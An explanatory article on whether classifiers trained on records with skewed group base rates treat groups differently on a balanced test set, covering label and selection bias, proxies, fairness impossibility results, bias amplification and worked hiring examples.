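# Whether classifiers trained on biased data treat groups differently on a balanced test

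## The question and the terms it needs

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, usually two, using patterns learned from past cases whose categories were recorded. Banks use classifiers on loan applications, hospitals on patient files, and employers on CVs. In the past cases, one sex, ethnic group or age band is often in the favourable category at a higher rate than another. This can be because the groups really differed, or because the records are wrong or leave people out. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, which studies how such programs treat different groups, want to know what happens to that difference when the classifier is applied to people among whom the groups do not differ.

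Suppose an employer trains a hiring classifier on old personnel records that label 50% of group A and 20% of group B "qualified". The employer then runs it on 1,000 new applicants from each group. These groups are equally qualified, with 500 people in each who could do the job. With invented numbers, the decisions might come out like this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, hired | 400 | 250 |
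| Qualified, turned down | 100 | 250 |
| Unqualified, hired | 100 | 25 |
| Unqualified, turned down | 400 | 475 |

The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose label is positive, which here means "qualified". The two groups' base rates are 50% and 20% in the old records, and 50% for both among the new applicants. The records come from the training distribution, the mix of people, features and labels that the model learns from. The applicants come from the deployment distribution, the mix that the employer uses the model on. Developers measure the model on a test distribution. They hope it resembles the deployment distribution, but it often resembles the old records.

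The selection rate is the share of a group that gets a positive prediction, which is 50% for A and 27.5% for B. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the classifier picks, 80% in A and 50% in B. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it picks, 20% in A and 5% in B. So B applicants are less likely to be picked than A applicants, whether or not they are qualified. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of those picked who are qualified. It is higher for B, at 91% compared with 80% for A, as one would expect if B applicants had to meet a higher standard.

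Most classifiers produce a score first and turn it into a decision with a cut-off. The scores are calibrated if, among people given the same score, the same share turn out positive in every group. If 40% of As with a certain score are qualified but 70% of Bs with that score are, the scores are not calibrated, and Bs lose jobs because they are scored too low relative to As.

Deleting the group column from the data may not help, because of proxies. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that can be used to predict group membership. The chapter *Classification*, from the textbook on fairness by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States were slightly correlated with being female. One such visit reveals almost nothing, but the many weak hints in a browsing history together identify gender rather well. A classifier trained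 without the group column can then infer it from the other columns and make essentially the same predictions. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how strong the proxies in a data set are by training a second classifier to predict the group from all the other features. They scored it by how often it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a widely used set of income data, and 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. A group-linked pattern is any regularity that ties predictions to group membership, directly or through proxies.

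### What "balanced" means

People call a data set balanced when its groups are the same size, when it has as many positive labels as negative ones, or when its groups have equal base rates. A data set can easily meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, suppose 80 of 100 As and 20 of 100 Bs have a positive label. The groups are the same size and there are 100 labels of each kind, but the base rates are 80% and 20%.

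Real data sets can have equal or nearly equal pass rates across groups even when their labels or group sizes are unbalanced. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) randomly removed girls who had passed from a set of school records. The remaining 532 students are half boys and half girls with identical pass rates, but 81% of the labels are passes. Another of their data sets covers 7,632 students on an online social science course. Only 11.6% of them are men, but the pass rates of men and women are within three percentage points of each other.

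From here on, a balanced test is a test set in which the groups have equal base rates. "Equal-sized groups" means that the groups match only in size.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes equal base rates from the assumption that two people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group. Groups with equal base rates can still differ in their features. For example, half the applicants in each group could be qualified, but most of the qualified applicants in group A through degrees and most of those in group B through experience. Because the two assumptions differ, one can still object that even a fair algorithm can fail the usual measures when base rates are equal.

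### Where the 20% could come from

If the old records drew on 1,000 members of group B, of whom 500 were actually qualified, a figure of 20% could still arise in at least two ways.

A prejudiced manager might have labeled 300 of a group's 500 qualified members "unqualified". The file would still include all 1,000 members of the group, but only 200 would have a positive label. This is label bias, which means that the recorded labels of one group are systematically wrong.

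Alternatively, every label is correct, but the training set includes only 125 of the 500 qualified Bs, along with all 500 unqualified Bs. Then 125 of the 625 Bs in the training set have a positive label, which is again 20%. This is selection bias, in which people enter the training set at rates that depend on their group, their label or both.

Underrepresentation alone doesn't make Bs look less often qualified. If the file holds just 100 of the 1,000 Bs, picked at random, about 50 of them are qualified and the base rate stays near 50%. The classifier may still be less accurate on group B because it has fewer examples to learn from.

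Alternatively, the 20% may have been correct for the people in the records, but the new applicants come from a different population.

Favier and colleagues formally distinguish the two biases. Label bias changes a person's label but not the rest of their record. Selection bias changes no individual record, but it multiplies the group's odds of a positive label by a constant, provided that entry to the file depends only on group and label. In the example, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:4, and they fall by the same factor for every combination of features. This constant factor is the starting point for deriving how base rates enter a model's log-odds.

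Favier and colleagues discuss two real cases, a US health care algorithm and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The health algorithm used patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on black patients with the same needs, so the labels understated their illness. In the Dutch case, the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, and its model rated people of other nationalities as riskier. The training data relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues suggest that people may have reported non-Dutch offenders more readily than Dutch ones, which would be selection bias, but they have not established this.

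Researchers define these terms differently. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, use "under-representation bias" for dropping group B's positive cases, which is selection bias under the definitions above. Legast and colleagues count the random removal of group members as a kind of selection bias, but under the definitions above it is underrepresentation.

### Biased training, clean test

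With ordinary data, nobody knows the true labels or who is missing, so nobody can tell how much of a gap between groups in the predictions came from bias in the records. Researchers therefore create the bias themselves. They start with data they are willing to treat as correct and set part of it aside for testing. They distort the rest in a known way and by a known amount, train a classifier on it, and compare how it treats the groups on the undistorted test data. Then they repeat this with more distortion, and with none, to see what changes.

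Legast and colleagues create label bias by lowering exam scores before applying the pass mark:

biased score = score − β × scale + noise

They subtract the penalty only from the disadvantaged group's scores. Its scale is half the distance between the lowest and highest scores, and β, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. On an exam graded from 0 to 20, a β of 0.2 lowers the grade of everyone in that group by two points, so with a pass mark of 10 (and ignoring the noise), those who scored 10 or 11 now fail. For selection bias, they remove people from the disadvantaged group at random, remove its low scorers preferentially, or remove its positive cases together with the advantaged group's negative ones. The second method imitates a job market in which less qualified women do not apply while equally qualified men do, so it makes the disadvantaged group look better than it is. Ceccon and colleagues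 use a blunter method for labels, flipping a chosen fraction of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, from none of them to all. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) also adds bias to the training data and tests on the original data.

Injected bias is tidier than human prejudice. To create a data set without that problem, Lenders and Calders primed annotators against male students, then asked them to guess from students' records whether they would pass. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses this data set because the real results are also known, so a model can be trained on the prejudiced guesses and tested on the real results.

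The clean test set matters because, if the employer tested the hiring classifier on more of the same mislabelled records, rejecting a qualified B whom the manager had marked as unqualified would count as correct. Legast and colleagues scored the same models on biased and clean versions of the test data. Label bias in the test set distorted accuracy and the gap in error rates, but not the gap in selection rates, which does not depend on labels. Selection bias distorted all five measures they tried.

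A clean test set can still be unbalanced. Ceccon and colleagues use "unbiased" to describe a test set that is a random sample of the original data, and in the Adult dataset 31% of the men but 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. Before they injected any bias, the true positive rates of their logistic regression, a simple standard model, already differed by 8 percentage points between men and women and by 36 between married and unmarried people. Such an experiment can measure how much the gap changes as the bias grows, but part of the gap was there at the start. Legast and colleagues begin with nearly equal base rates, which makes their results easier to interpret. They cannot guarantee that their original grades were free of prejudice, but they can measure the effect of the added bias.

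### Why unequal base rates force measures apart

When a classifier has different error rates for two groups, its defenders can often blame the base rates, and often they have a point. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an identity that holds for any classifier in any group:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of actual positives that the classifier misses, so 1 − FNR is the true positive rate. The identity follows from these definitions. True positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of false positives per true positive, gives the share of the group that are false positives. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share that are actual negatives,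 gives the FPR.

Suppose a classifier is tested on data with the base rates of the old records, 50% for group A and 20% for group B, and has a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups. Its false positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. Any classifier with the same PPV and false negative rate would have this gap on these data, however carefully it was built. Making the false positive rates equal would require letting either the PPV or the false negative rate differ between the groups.

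Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A "positive" here is someone who reoffends, so being selected is bad for the defendant. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those rates, and with equal PPV and equal false negative rates, the identity gives black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high. Black defendants also had the lower false negative rate, which raises the ratio further.

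Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. They require strict calibration in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 are positive. They also require actual positives to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise actual negatives. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

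To prove this, let x be the average score of the negatives and y that of the positives. Calibration makes the total score in a group equal to its number of positives, so, per person, (1 − p)x + py = p, where p is the base rate. With a base rate of 50% this becomes x + y = 1, and with 20% it becomes 4x + y = 1. The only values that satisfy both are x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even coming close on all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

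The same limit applies to selection rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) showed that a classifier can have equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups only if base rates are equal or the classifier is no better than chance. In the paper's invented mortgage example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. A classifier that approves 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group meets both conditions but is useless to the bank.

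This defence does not apply on a balanced test. With a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% for both groups, the identity gives both a false positive rate of 20%. Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates in their theory for this reason. They concede that the assumption may not be realistic everywhere, but point to alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest them at very different rates. In the hiring table, the 22.5-point gap in selection rates is the average of the 30-point gap in true positive rates and the 15-point gap in false positive rates, and none of it reflects a difference in the proportion of people who were qualified.

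Equal base rates make equality possible but do not guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues achieve it by giving everyone the same score, which does not help anyone choose between people. A more useful classifier might still make more mistakes about group B if, say, CVs reveal less about its members. The best comparison is therefore with a second classifier trained on undistorted records and given the same balanced test.

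Even if the gap appears only after training on the distorted records, people still disagree about where the unfairness lies. One view places it in the training distribution, since a model that fits records with base rates of 50% for group A and 20% for group B will tend to score a member of B below a member of A with the same CV. Another places it in the learning procedure, because two methods trained on the same records can reproduce very different amounts of the group-linked pattern. A third view holds that a classifier is unfair only relative to the population it is used on, so the same model can be fair in one place and unfair in another.

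## The view that the training distribution decides

The case for blaming the training distribution starts with algebra showing that a classifier that fits its training records well builds each group's base rate in those records into its scores. The classifier then applies that base rate to new people, even if the rate is wrong for them. On this view, the choice of learning algorithm matters little, because any algorithm that predicts the records accurately will produce roughly the same scores.

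### How the base rate gets into the score

Let y be 1 for a qualified person and 0 for an unqualified one, let x stand for the features on the CV, and let g be the group. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds that the person is qualified:

P(y=1 | x, g) / P(y=0 | x, g) = [P(x | y=1, g) / P(x | y=0, g)] × [P(y=1 | g) / P(y=0 | g)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how common such a CV is among the group's qualified members with how common it is among the unqualified ones. The second factor is the odds that a member of the group is qualified, before anyone has looked at the CV. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

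log-odds(y=1 | x, g) = log-likelihood ratio of x + logit(base rate of g)

Here logit(p) means log[p/(1 − p)]. The model learns only from the training records, so the base rate in the last term is the training base rate. In natural logarithms, the logit is 0 for group A's 50% and −1.39 for group B's 20%. If a CV is equally good evidence in both groups, a model that fits the records exactly will score every member of group B 1.39 below a member of group A with the same CV, however strong the CV is. This gap is the logarithm of 4, the factor by which selection bias cut group B's odds in the employer's example.

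In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use Bayes' rule in a similar way but split the result into three factors: one for the features that really indicate the label, one for an attribute such as group, and one for how common the label is overall. This separates the effect of group from the effect of the overall label rate, which are easy to confuse. If the employer's groups are the same size, 35% of the people in the records are qualified. The shortage of positive labels lowers everyone's log-odds by 0.62. Only the link between group and label affects the groups differently, adding 0.62 back for As and subtracting another 0.77 for Bs.

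A neural network appears to do something like this too, although nobody programs it with Bayes' rule. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that, to get the best average accuracy across all combinations of group and label, one would have to subtract the logarithm of each combination's share of the training data from an ordinary network's outputs. With equal-sized groups, qualified Bs make up 10% of the employer's file and unqualified Bs 40%, so the correction for a B is log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39 again.

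That result is about an ideal network, but some evidence comes from a real one. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, most of the training pictures show water birds on water and land birds on land, so the background predicts the label much as group does here. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that a trained network's outputs for the bird alone and the background alone added up to a good approximation of its output for the whole picture. This supports the additive form of the equation, but it doesn't establish that the background's contribution is the size the training frequencies would predict.

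### A worked example

The CV can be reduced to a single number x, such as the result of a work test. Suppose x is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is +1 among qualified people and −1 among unqualified people. Both groups have these distributions, in the records and among the new applicants. The log-likelihood ratio is then (x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x, so the model's log-odds are 2x for an A and 2x − 1.39 for a B.

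With a cut-off of 0.5 on the probability, the classifier picks everyone whose log-odds are above zero. An A needs an x above 0, but a B needs an x above 0.69. On a balanced test, where half of each group is qualified, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on x | 0 | 0.69 |
| True positive rate | 84% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 33% |

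Suppose an A and a B both apply with an x of 0.5. The model gives the A a 73% chance of being qualified and the B a 40% chance, so it hires the A and turns down the B. Among the new applicants, 73% of those with that x are qualified in both groups. The model's scores for Bs were calibrated in the records but are too low for the new applicants.

The disparity depends heavily on how informative x is. The offset is always 1.39. It determines the prediction in most cases when the features are weak, but the large likelihood ratios that strong features produce outweigh it.

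| Mean of x for qualified / unqualified | B's cut-off on x | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 / −0.5 | 1.39 | 69% | 19% | 50 points |
| +1 / −1 | 0.69 | 84% | 62% | 22 points |
| +2 / −2 | 0.35 | 98% | 95% | under 3 points |

So the same skew in the records can harm group B severely or barely affect it. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) states that when training data lack positive cases from a disadvantaged group, a model will predict mostly negative outcomes for that group. This is right when the features are weak, as the classifier then picks only 11% of Bs. But the statement is too sweeping, because the classifier picks 48% of Bs with the strongest features in the table.

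Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied the case where each group's base rate changes after training, but the distribution of features stays the same among the group's qualified members and among its unqualified members. They proved that a fixed classifier then keeps the same true and false positive rates in every group. If only 20% of the new Bs were qualified, as in the records, the classifier would still pick 62% of the qualified ones and 5% of the unqualified ones. Group B's selection rate would be 16%, compared with 33% on the balanced test, because it also depends on the share of the group that is qualified. In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 points however far the base rates moved, while the gap in selection rates went from almost nothing to over 20 points.

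If the classifier were tested on more of the old records, the gap in selection rates between the groups would be 34 points. Half of that gap remains on the balanced test, where different base rates can't explain it. This supports the view that the training data is responsible.

There is also reason to expect a good algorithm to learn the offset. Among people like those in the records, the classifier gets 11% of Bs wrong, but it would get 16% wrong if it used group A's cut-off for them. Rewarding an algorithm for accuracy on the records therefore rewards it for holding Bs to a higher standard. On the balanced test, that standard raises the error rate for Bs from 16% to 21%, but this increase isn't visible during training.

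### Why hiding the group may not help

Deleting the group column works if x is the only feature left. The classifier can then no longer tell As from Bs, so it uses the overall base rate of 35% for everyone. It sets one cut-off at 0.31 and picks a little over 75% of the qualified people in each group.

Now suppose the file also contains a proxy, such as neighbourhood, that indicates the right group 90% of the time. The groups are the same size, and the proxy is equally reliable for qualified and unqualified people. Of the people the proxy marks as As, 90% are As and 10% are Bs, so their training base rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20%, or 47%. For people it marks as Bs, the rate is 23%. The model can learn both rates without the group column, and they give cut-offs of 0.06 and 0.60.

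Qualified people who look like As have an 83% chance of being picked, and those who look like Bs have a 65% chance. Since nine in ten As look like As and nine in ten Bs look like Bs, the true positive rates are 81% for As and 67% for Bs. Deleting the column has reduced the gap from 22 points to 14, but it also harms the one A in ten who looks like a B and now faces the stricter cut-off. A proxy that is right only 75% of the time would leave a gap of about 5 points.

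Real data sets can also contain strong proxies, as Ceccon and colleagues found for sex in the Adult income data. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, fitted a logistic regression to the same data with and without the group column. Removing the column made the scores only slightly less well calibrated for each group. Either the group could be predicted from the remaining columns, which would be a proxy effect, or those columns themselves accounted for most of the difference in income. Calibration results can't show which explanation is correct.

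### Same algorithm, same test, different records

The argument for blaming the training distribution can now go in steps.

1. Choose a learning algorithm and a balanced test, and keep both fixed.
2. Train on records in which 50% of each group is qualified. Both groups get a cut-off of 0 on x, and the classifier picks 84% of the qualified people in each.
3. Train again on records with base rates of 50% for A and 20% for B. The true positive rates are now 22 points apart, in A's favour.
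4. Swap the two base rates in the records. The gap is again 22 points, but in B's favour.
5. Only the records changed between these runs, so the records caused the change in disparity.

This is a sound argument that the training distribution matters. Showing that it decides the outcome also requires ruling out that another algorithm, trained on the same records, would have treated the groups differently. Steps 1 to 5 don't rule this out because they use only one algorithm.

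Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved a lower bound on how much average scores must differ between groups among people with the same true label. The bound is the product of two quantities, minus a term that shrinks as the model approaches the best possible predictor. The first quantity is how much base rates vary between groups, and the second is the share of the variation in the labels that the features and the group together leave unexplained. The theorem covers any score, whatever algorithm produced it, so any algorithm that comes close to the best possible prediction will have the gap. The second quantity also explains why the gap in the table above was largest when x was least informative.

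More data do not remove this bound. Training on larger parts of the Adult data made the scores better calibrated by group but did not shrink the gap between groups among people with the same true label. A very poor model could escape the bound, for example by giving everyone the same score. For models that predict well but not as well as possible, the theorem leaves some room for the algorithm to affect the gap.

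### LeCun, Gebru and the face that turned white

The most famous statement of this view is a June 2020 tweet by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. People were trying out PULSE, a model from Duke University that turns a pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one, and it had turned a pixelated Barack Obama into a white man. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange that followed. LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that the network had learned from photographs of mainly white people, and that exactly the same system would make everyone look African if trained on a data set from Senegal. This is the argument from steps 1 to 5, though the Senegal result is only a prediction.

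Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She referred LeCun to a tutorial she had just given with a colleague. VentureBeat reported that she said in the tutorial that fairness was about society as well as data sets and mathematics, and that engineers could not shy away from this.

LeCun then narrowed his claim, pointing out that he had not written that systems are biased *only* when data are biased. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its objective, and how people deploy it. But he still considered data the primary source in modern systems. Engineers used to design features by hand and could build their prejudices into them, whereas deep networks learn features from raw inputs. He argued that choosing one standard type of network over another would not in itself bias a system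 towards certain people.

Several researchers disputed this. Maxim Raginsky called it a bold assertion that needed proof, since learning depends on the data, architecture, training algorithm and objective together. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that a model trained on the whole American population to minimise squared error would still make almost everyone look white, while a different error measure might make more people look black. David Ha of Google, quoted in Synced (2020), objected that researchers measure progress on biased data, so those biases also affect how they design systems. His objection complicates both positions, because it implies that the algorithm carries bias that came from data.

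LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. He was explaining why one model produced white faces, and she was talking about what harms people. The algebra supports his explanation, at least for classifiers, but has no bearing on her question. PULSE's creators also blamed racially unbalanced training data. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that they retrained the model on a more diverse set, after which its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%, so 10% to 21% of cases were still wrong.

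### Changing the records and retraining

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) apply a strong form of this view to ordinary classifiers in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*. They call a model's preference for one group superficial and say its underlying cause is the statistical association between group and label in the training data. Their method takes some people from the advantaged group who have positive labels and changes only their recorded group, until group and label are no longer correlated. Across ten standard tasks and six types of model, the method raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by 17.5% on average and cut three common measures of disparity by 47% to 58%.

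The size of that effect is good evidence that the association matters. About half of the disparity remained, though, and proxies are a likely reason, since editing the group column leaves features such as neighbourhood and job title unchanged. Xiao and colleagues recognise this, and a second version of their method adjusts the group column further to compensate for the other features.

Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, are more cautious. They call training samples "the most important and obvious source of bias", but also list model architecture and changes between training and deployment as causes. To find which individual records make a model unfair, they asked how the model's disparity would change if the person in each record had belonged to another group, received another label, or had different features.

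Retraining the model after each change to a training example would take far too long, so Yao and Liu estimated the effects with an influence function, a formula that uses the slope and curvature of the model's error. Changing someone's group may require changing other features too, because a woman's loan application might have looked different had she been a man. They therefore trained a second network to turn features typical of one group into features typical of the other, and used the original model to assign the new label. They then replaced the records with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model.

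On four data sets, including Adult and COMPAS, all three of their disparity measures improved significantly. To see if the method would find a planted fault, they also tripled the number of high-earning men in the Adult training data. This made the disparity worse, and almost all the records the method flagged were men's. Changing labels helped on the real data, but it didn't help on artificial data with clean labels until they added errors to those labels as well.

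These tests show that one can find harmful records and reduce a disparity by altering them, but they are weaker evidence about where the disparity came from. On COMPAS, Yao and Liu compared their method with one that leaves the records alone and constrains the learning algorithm, and the two did about equally well. Inferring the cause from a successful repair would therefore implicate the algorithm as much as the data. Another weakness is that the altered records get their labels from the original model, which is itself suspected of bias.

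### Collecting more data

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, also look to data for the remedy, but they focus mainly on how much data there is and what it measures. They split each group's error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the extra error from a model that is too rigid to fit the group. Variance is the extra error from learning from one particular limited sample. The disparity between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

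Variance, noise and bias each have a different remedy. Collecting more examples helps when a group has high variance. Measuring more features helps when its noise is higher, because the existing features don't contain enough information about that group. A more flexible model helps when its bias is higher. Chen and colleagues object to forcing error rates to be equal because this often works by making predictions worse for some people, which is hard to defend in a hospital.

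Their test on the Adult data used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and left out sex as a feature. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40%. They fitted curves to these results and estimated that, with unlimited data from the same source, gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain.

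The derivation explains both findings. With more records from the same source, the model estimates everything more precisely, including the offset, so the part of the disparity due to chance disappears and the part due to base rates stays. With the full data, women had more false negatives than men (45% against 39%) and fewer false positives (3% against 11%). A lower base rate in the records shifts both error rates in these directions. The base rate may not be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found signs that men's incomes were noisier.

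Two of their other results fit the base-rate explanation less well. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, error rates for Hispanic and Black patients were very different, although their death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, were too close to produce much of an offset. In a model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews, they estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the disparity entirely, so the problem was probably a shortage of examples. Both cases still support blaming the data in a broad sense, but an auditor who looked only at base rates would have missed both disparities.

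Chen and colleagues exclude prejudice in the labels from the scope of their work, which limits the remedy a good deal. If the employer collects another 10,000 records from the same prejudiced manager, the model will learn the manager's opinion of group B more accurately.

### What the derivation assumes

The offset is exactly 1.39 only if the model can represent the true pattern. Logistic regression with a group column can, because the log-odds in the example are a straight line in x plus a constant for each group. A shallow decision tree can't represent that line exactly, and a regression with a penalty on large coefficients will shrink the constant. Such models may reproduce only part of the base-rate difference in the records, or they may exaggerate it, which researchers call bias amplification.

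It also needs plenty of data. With only 100 Bs in the records, chance typically moves the observed base rate by about 4 points in either direction. A model that learned a base rate of 16% would pick 57% of qualified Bs on the balanced test, and one that learned 24% would pick 66%. With 10,000 Bs, the typical error is 0.4 points and hardly matters. Results for small groups therefore depend heavily on which records happened to survive, even if the records are right on average.

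The features must mean the same thing later on. Asiaee and Aryan consider this most plausible when the underlying risk changes, as when a disease becomes more common in one group but its symptoms stay the same. If qualified members of group B start to arrive with different kinds of CV, the 62% and 5% no longer apply, and adding a constant to group B's scores is not enough to undo the damage.

Finally, the labels have to be correct. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists mismeasured features, missing variables and bias in past decisions among the reasons predictions learned from records go wrong. If some qualified Bs are missing from the data, those who remain still look like qualified Bs, and only the base rate is wrong. But if a manager has marked qualified Bs as unqualified, their good CVs become negative examples, so the model learns the wrong likelihood ratio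 as well as the wrong base rate, and no single offset describes the result.

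## The view that the learning procedure decides how much is carried over

The offset of 1.39 in the employer's example is what a model learns if it fits the records exactly. Real models only come close, and a small departure from the exact fit can change the disparity a great deal. Suppose three classifiers treat the work test in the same way, but one learns half of group B's offset, another learns all of it, and another learns one and a half times as much. If the groups are the same size, the results are:

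| Share of the offset learned | Error rate on the old records | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap on the balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 14.1% | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| All | 13.5% | 84% | 62% | 22 points |
| One and a half times | 13.9% | 84% | 48% | 36 points |

The error rates lie within 0.6 points of each other, a difference that a test on 1,000 held-out records would often miss. An employer who compared these classifiers by accuracy could easily end up with any of them, even though they treat qualified Bs very differently. The lower bound that Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved evidently allows results to vary a lot between algorithms.

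### Hooker's essay

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, Sara Hooker (2021), then a researcher at Google Brain, disputed the belief that a model reflects the bias in its data without adding harm of its own. Hooker argued that re-sampling or re-weighting the records works only if developers know in advance which sensitive features are causing problems, and have complete labels for those features and all their proxies. For large collections of images or text, they usually have neither the knowledge nor the labels. Some bias therefore stays in the data, and the harm it does depends on the model's architecture, its loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) and how long it trains.

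Developers already accept that such choices affect accuracy. Hooker argues that the choices also affect things the loss function leaves out, such as which people the model gets wrong. She and her colleagues had studied compression, which makes a network smaller by deleting connections or storing its numbers less precisely. The compressed networks kept their performance on common cases but did worse on rare ones, including people whose age or gender was less common in the data. Other researchers found that differential privacy, which limits and blurs each person's influence on a model, reduced accuracy most on darker-skinned faces and on tweets in African-American English. Stopping training early can also have this effect, because networks learn rare and difficult examples late.

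The compression and privacy results are good evidence because only the learning procedure changed. But they mostly concern underrepresentation and accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether compression would enlarge the offset a model learns from skewed base rates.

Hooker worries that people who build models will treat bias as somebody else's problem if they think it lies in the data set. She argues that changing the model is often more feasible than labelling everything, though she does not want developers to ignore the data.

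### How a cut-off exaggerates a gap

Bias amplification is the part of a group difference in predictions that exceeds the difference in the data:

amplification = (selection rate of A − selection rate of B) − (base rate of A − base rate of B)

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, a simplified version of a measure from *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021). Researchers normally compute it on test data that resemble the training data. When tested on more of the old records, the employer's classifier picks 50% of As and 16% of Bs, a gap of 34 points. The base rates in those records differ by 30 points, so the amplification is 4 points.

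Wang and colleagues also show which errors produce the 4-point gap. In any group, the selection rate minus the base rate equals the share of members wrongly picked minus the share wrongly turned down. For group A, both shares are about 8%, so they cancel. For group B, the classifier wrongly picks 3.6% and wrongly turns down 7.6%, so the selection rate is 4 points below the base rate.

This classifier learned the offset exactly. Its scores are calibrated on the old records, so each group's average score equals its base rate, and the scores don't amplify the difference between the groups. The exaggeration comes from turning scores into decisions. In the extreme case, the features are useless and the base rates are 60% for A and 40% for B. Every A then scores 0.6 and every B scores 0.4, so a cut-off of 0.5 selects all the As and none of the Bs, which turns a 20-point difference in the records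 into a 100-point difference in the decisions.

Useful features limit this effect because they help the classifier predict when a person's label differs from the group's usual one. If the work test provides little information, the most accurate guess for nearly every B is "unqualified", since 80% of Bs in the records have that label.

| Mean of x for qualified / unqualified | Amplification on the old records | Gap in selection rates on the balanced test |
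|---|---|---|
| +0.5 / −0.5 | 14 points | 39 points |
| +1 / −1 | 4 points | 17 points |
| +2 / −2 | 0.2 points | 2 points |

The last column is larger in every row because amplification is only what the model adds to the gap already in the records. A model with no amplification would still pick Bs 30 points less often than As on the old records, which could be unfair if the records are wrong.

### Women, cooking and the choice of measure

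Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) brought amplification to wide attention with *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained one model to label activities, and who was doing them, in about 60,000 photographs, and another to label objects. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs but 84% in the model's predictions, while men's share of the people serving fell from 40% to 12%. Across 212 activities, the gender that was more common in training gained 5 percentage points on average, and 7.2 points for activities where it had at least 70%. For objects, the average gain was 3.6 points.

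These figures have a different denominator from the hiring example. Zhao and colleagues took the images that the model labelled "cooking" and measured what share it also labelled as women. Wang and Russakovsky pointed out that this mixes two errors, predicting "cooking" because the image shows a woman and predicting "woman" because the image shows cooking. In the object data, for example, the model under-predicted keyboards in pictures of men but over-predicted men in pictures with keyboards, so the fault lay in recognising gender. The original measure showed only that keyboards had become more male. Only the first kind of error, in which the person's gender affects the predicted activity or object, resembles the hiring problem.

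The original measure also gets the direction wrong when one group is much larger. The object data had about two and a half times as many men as women, and men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens. The measure therefore classed ovens as male, although a larger share of women than of men were pictured with one.

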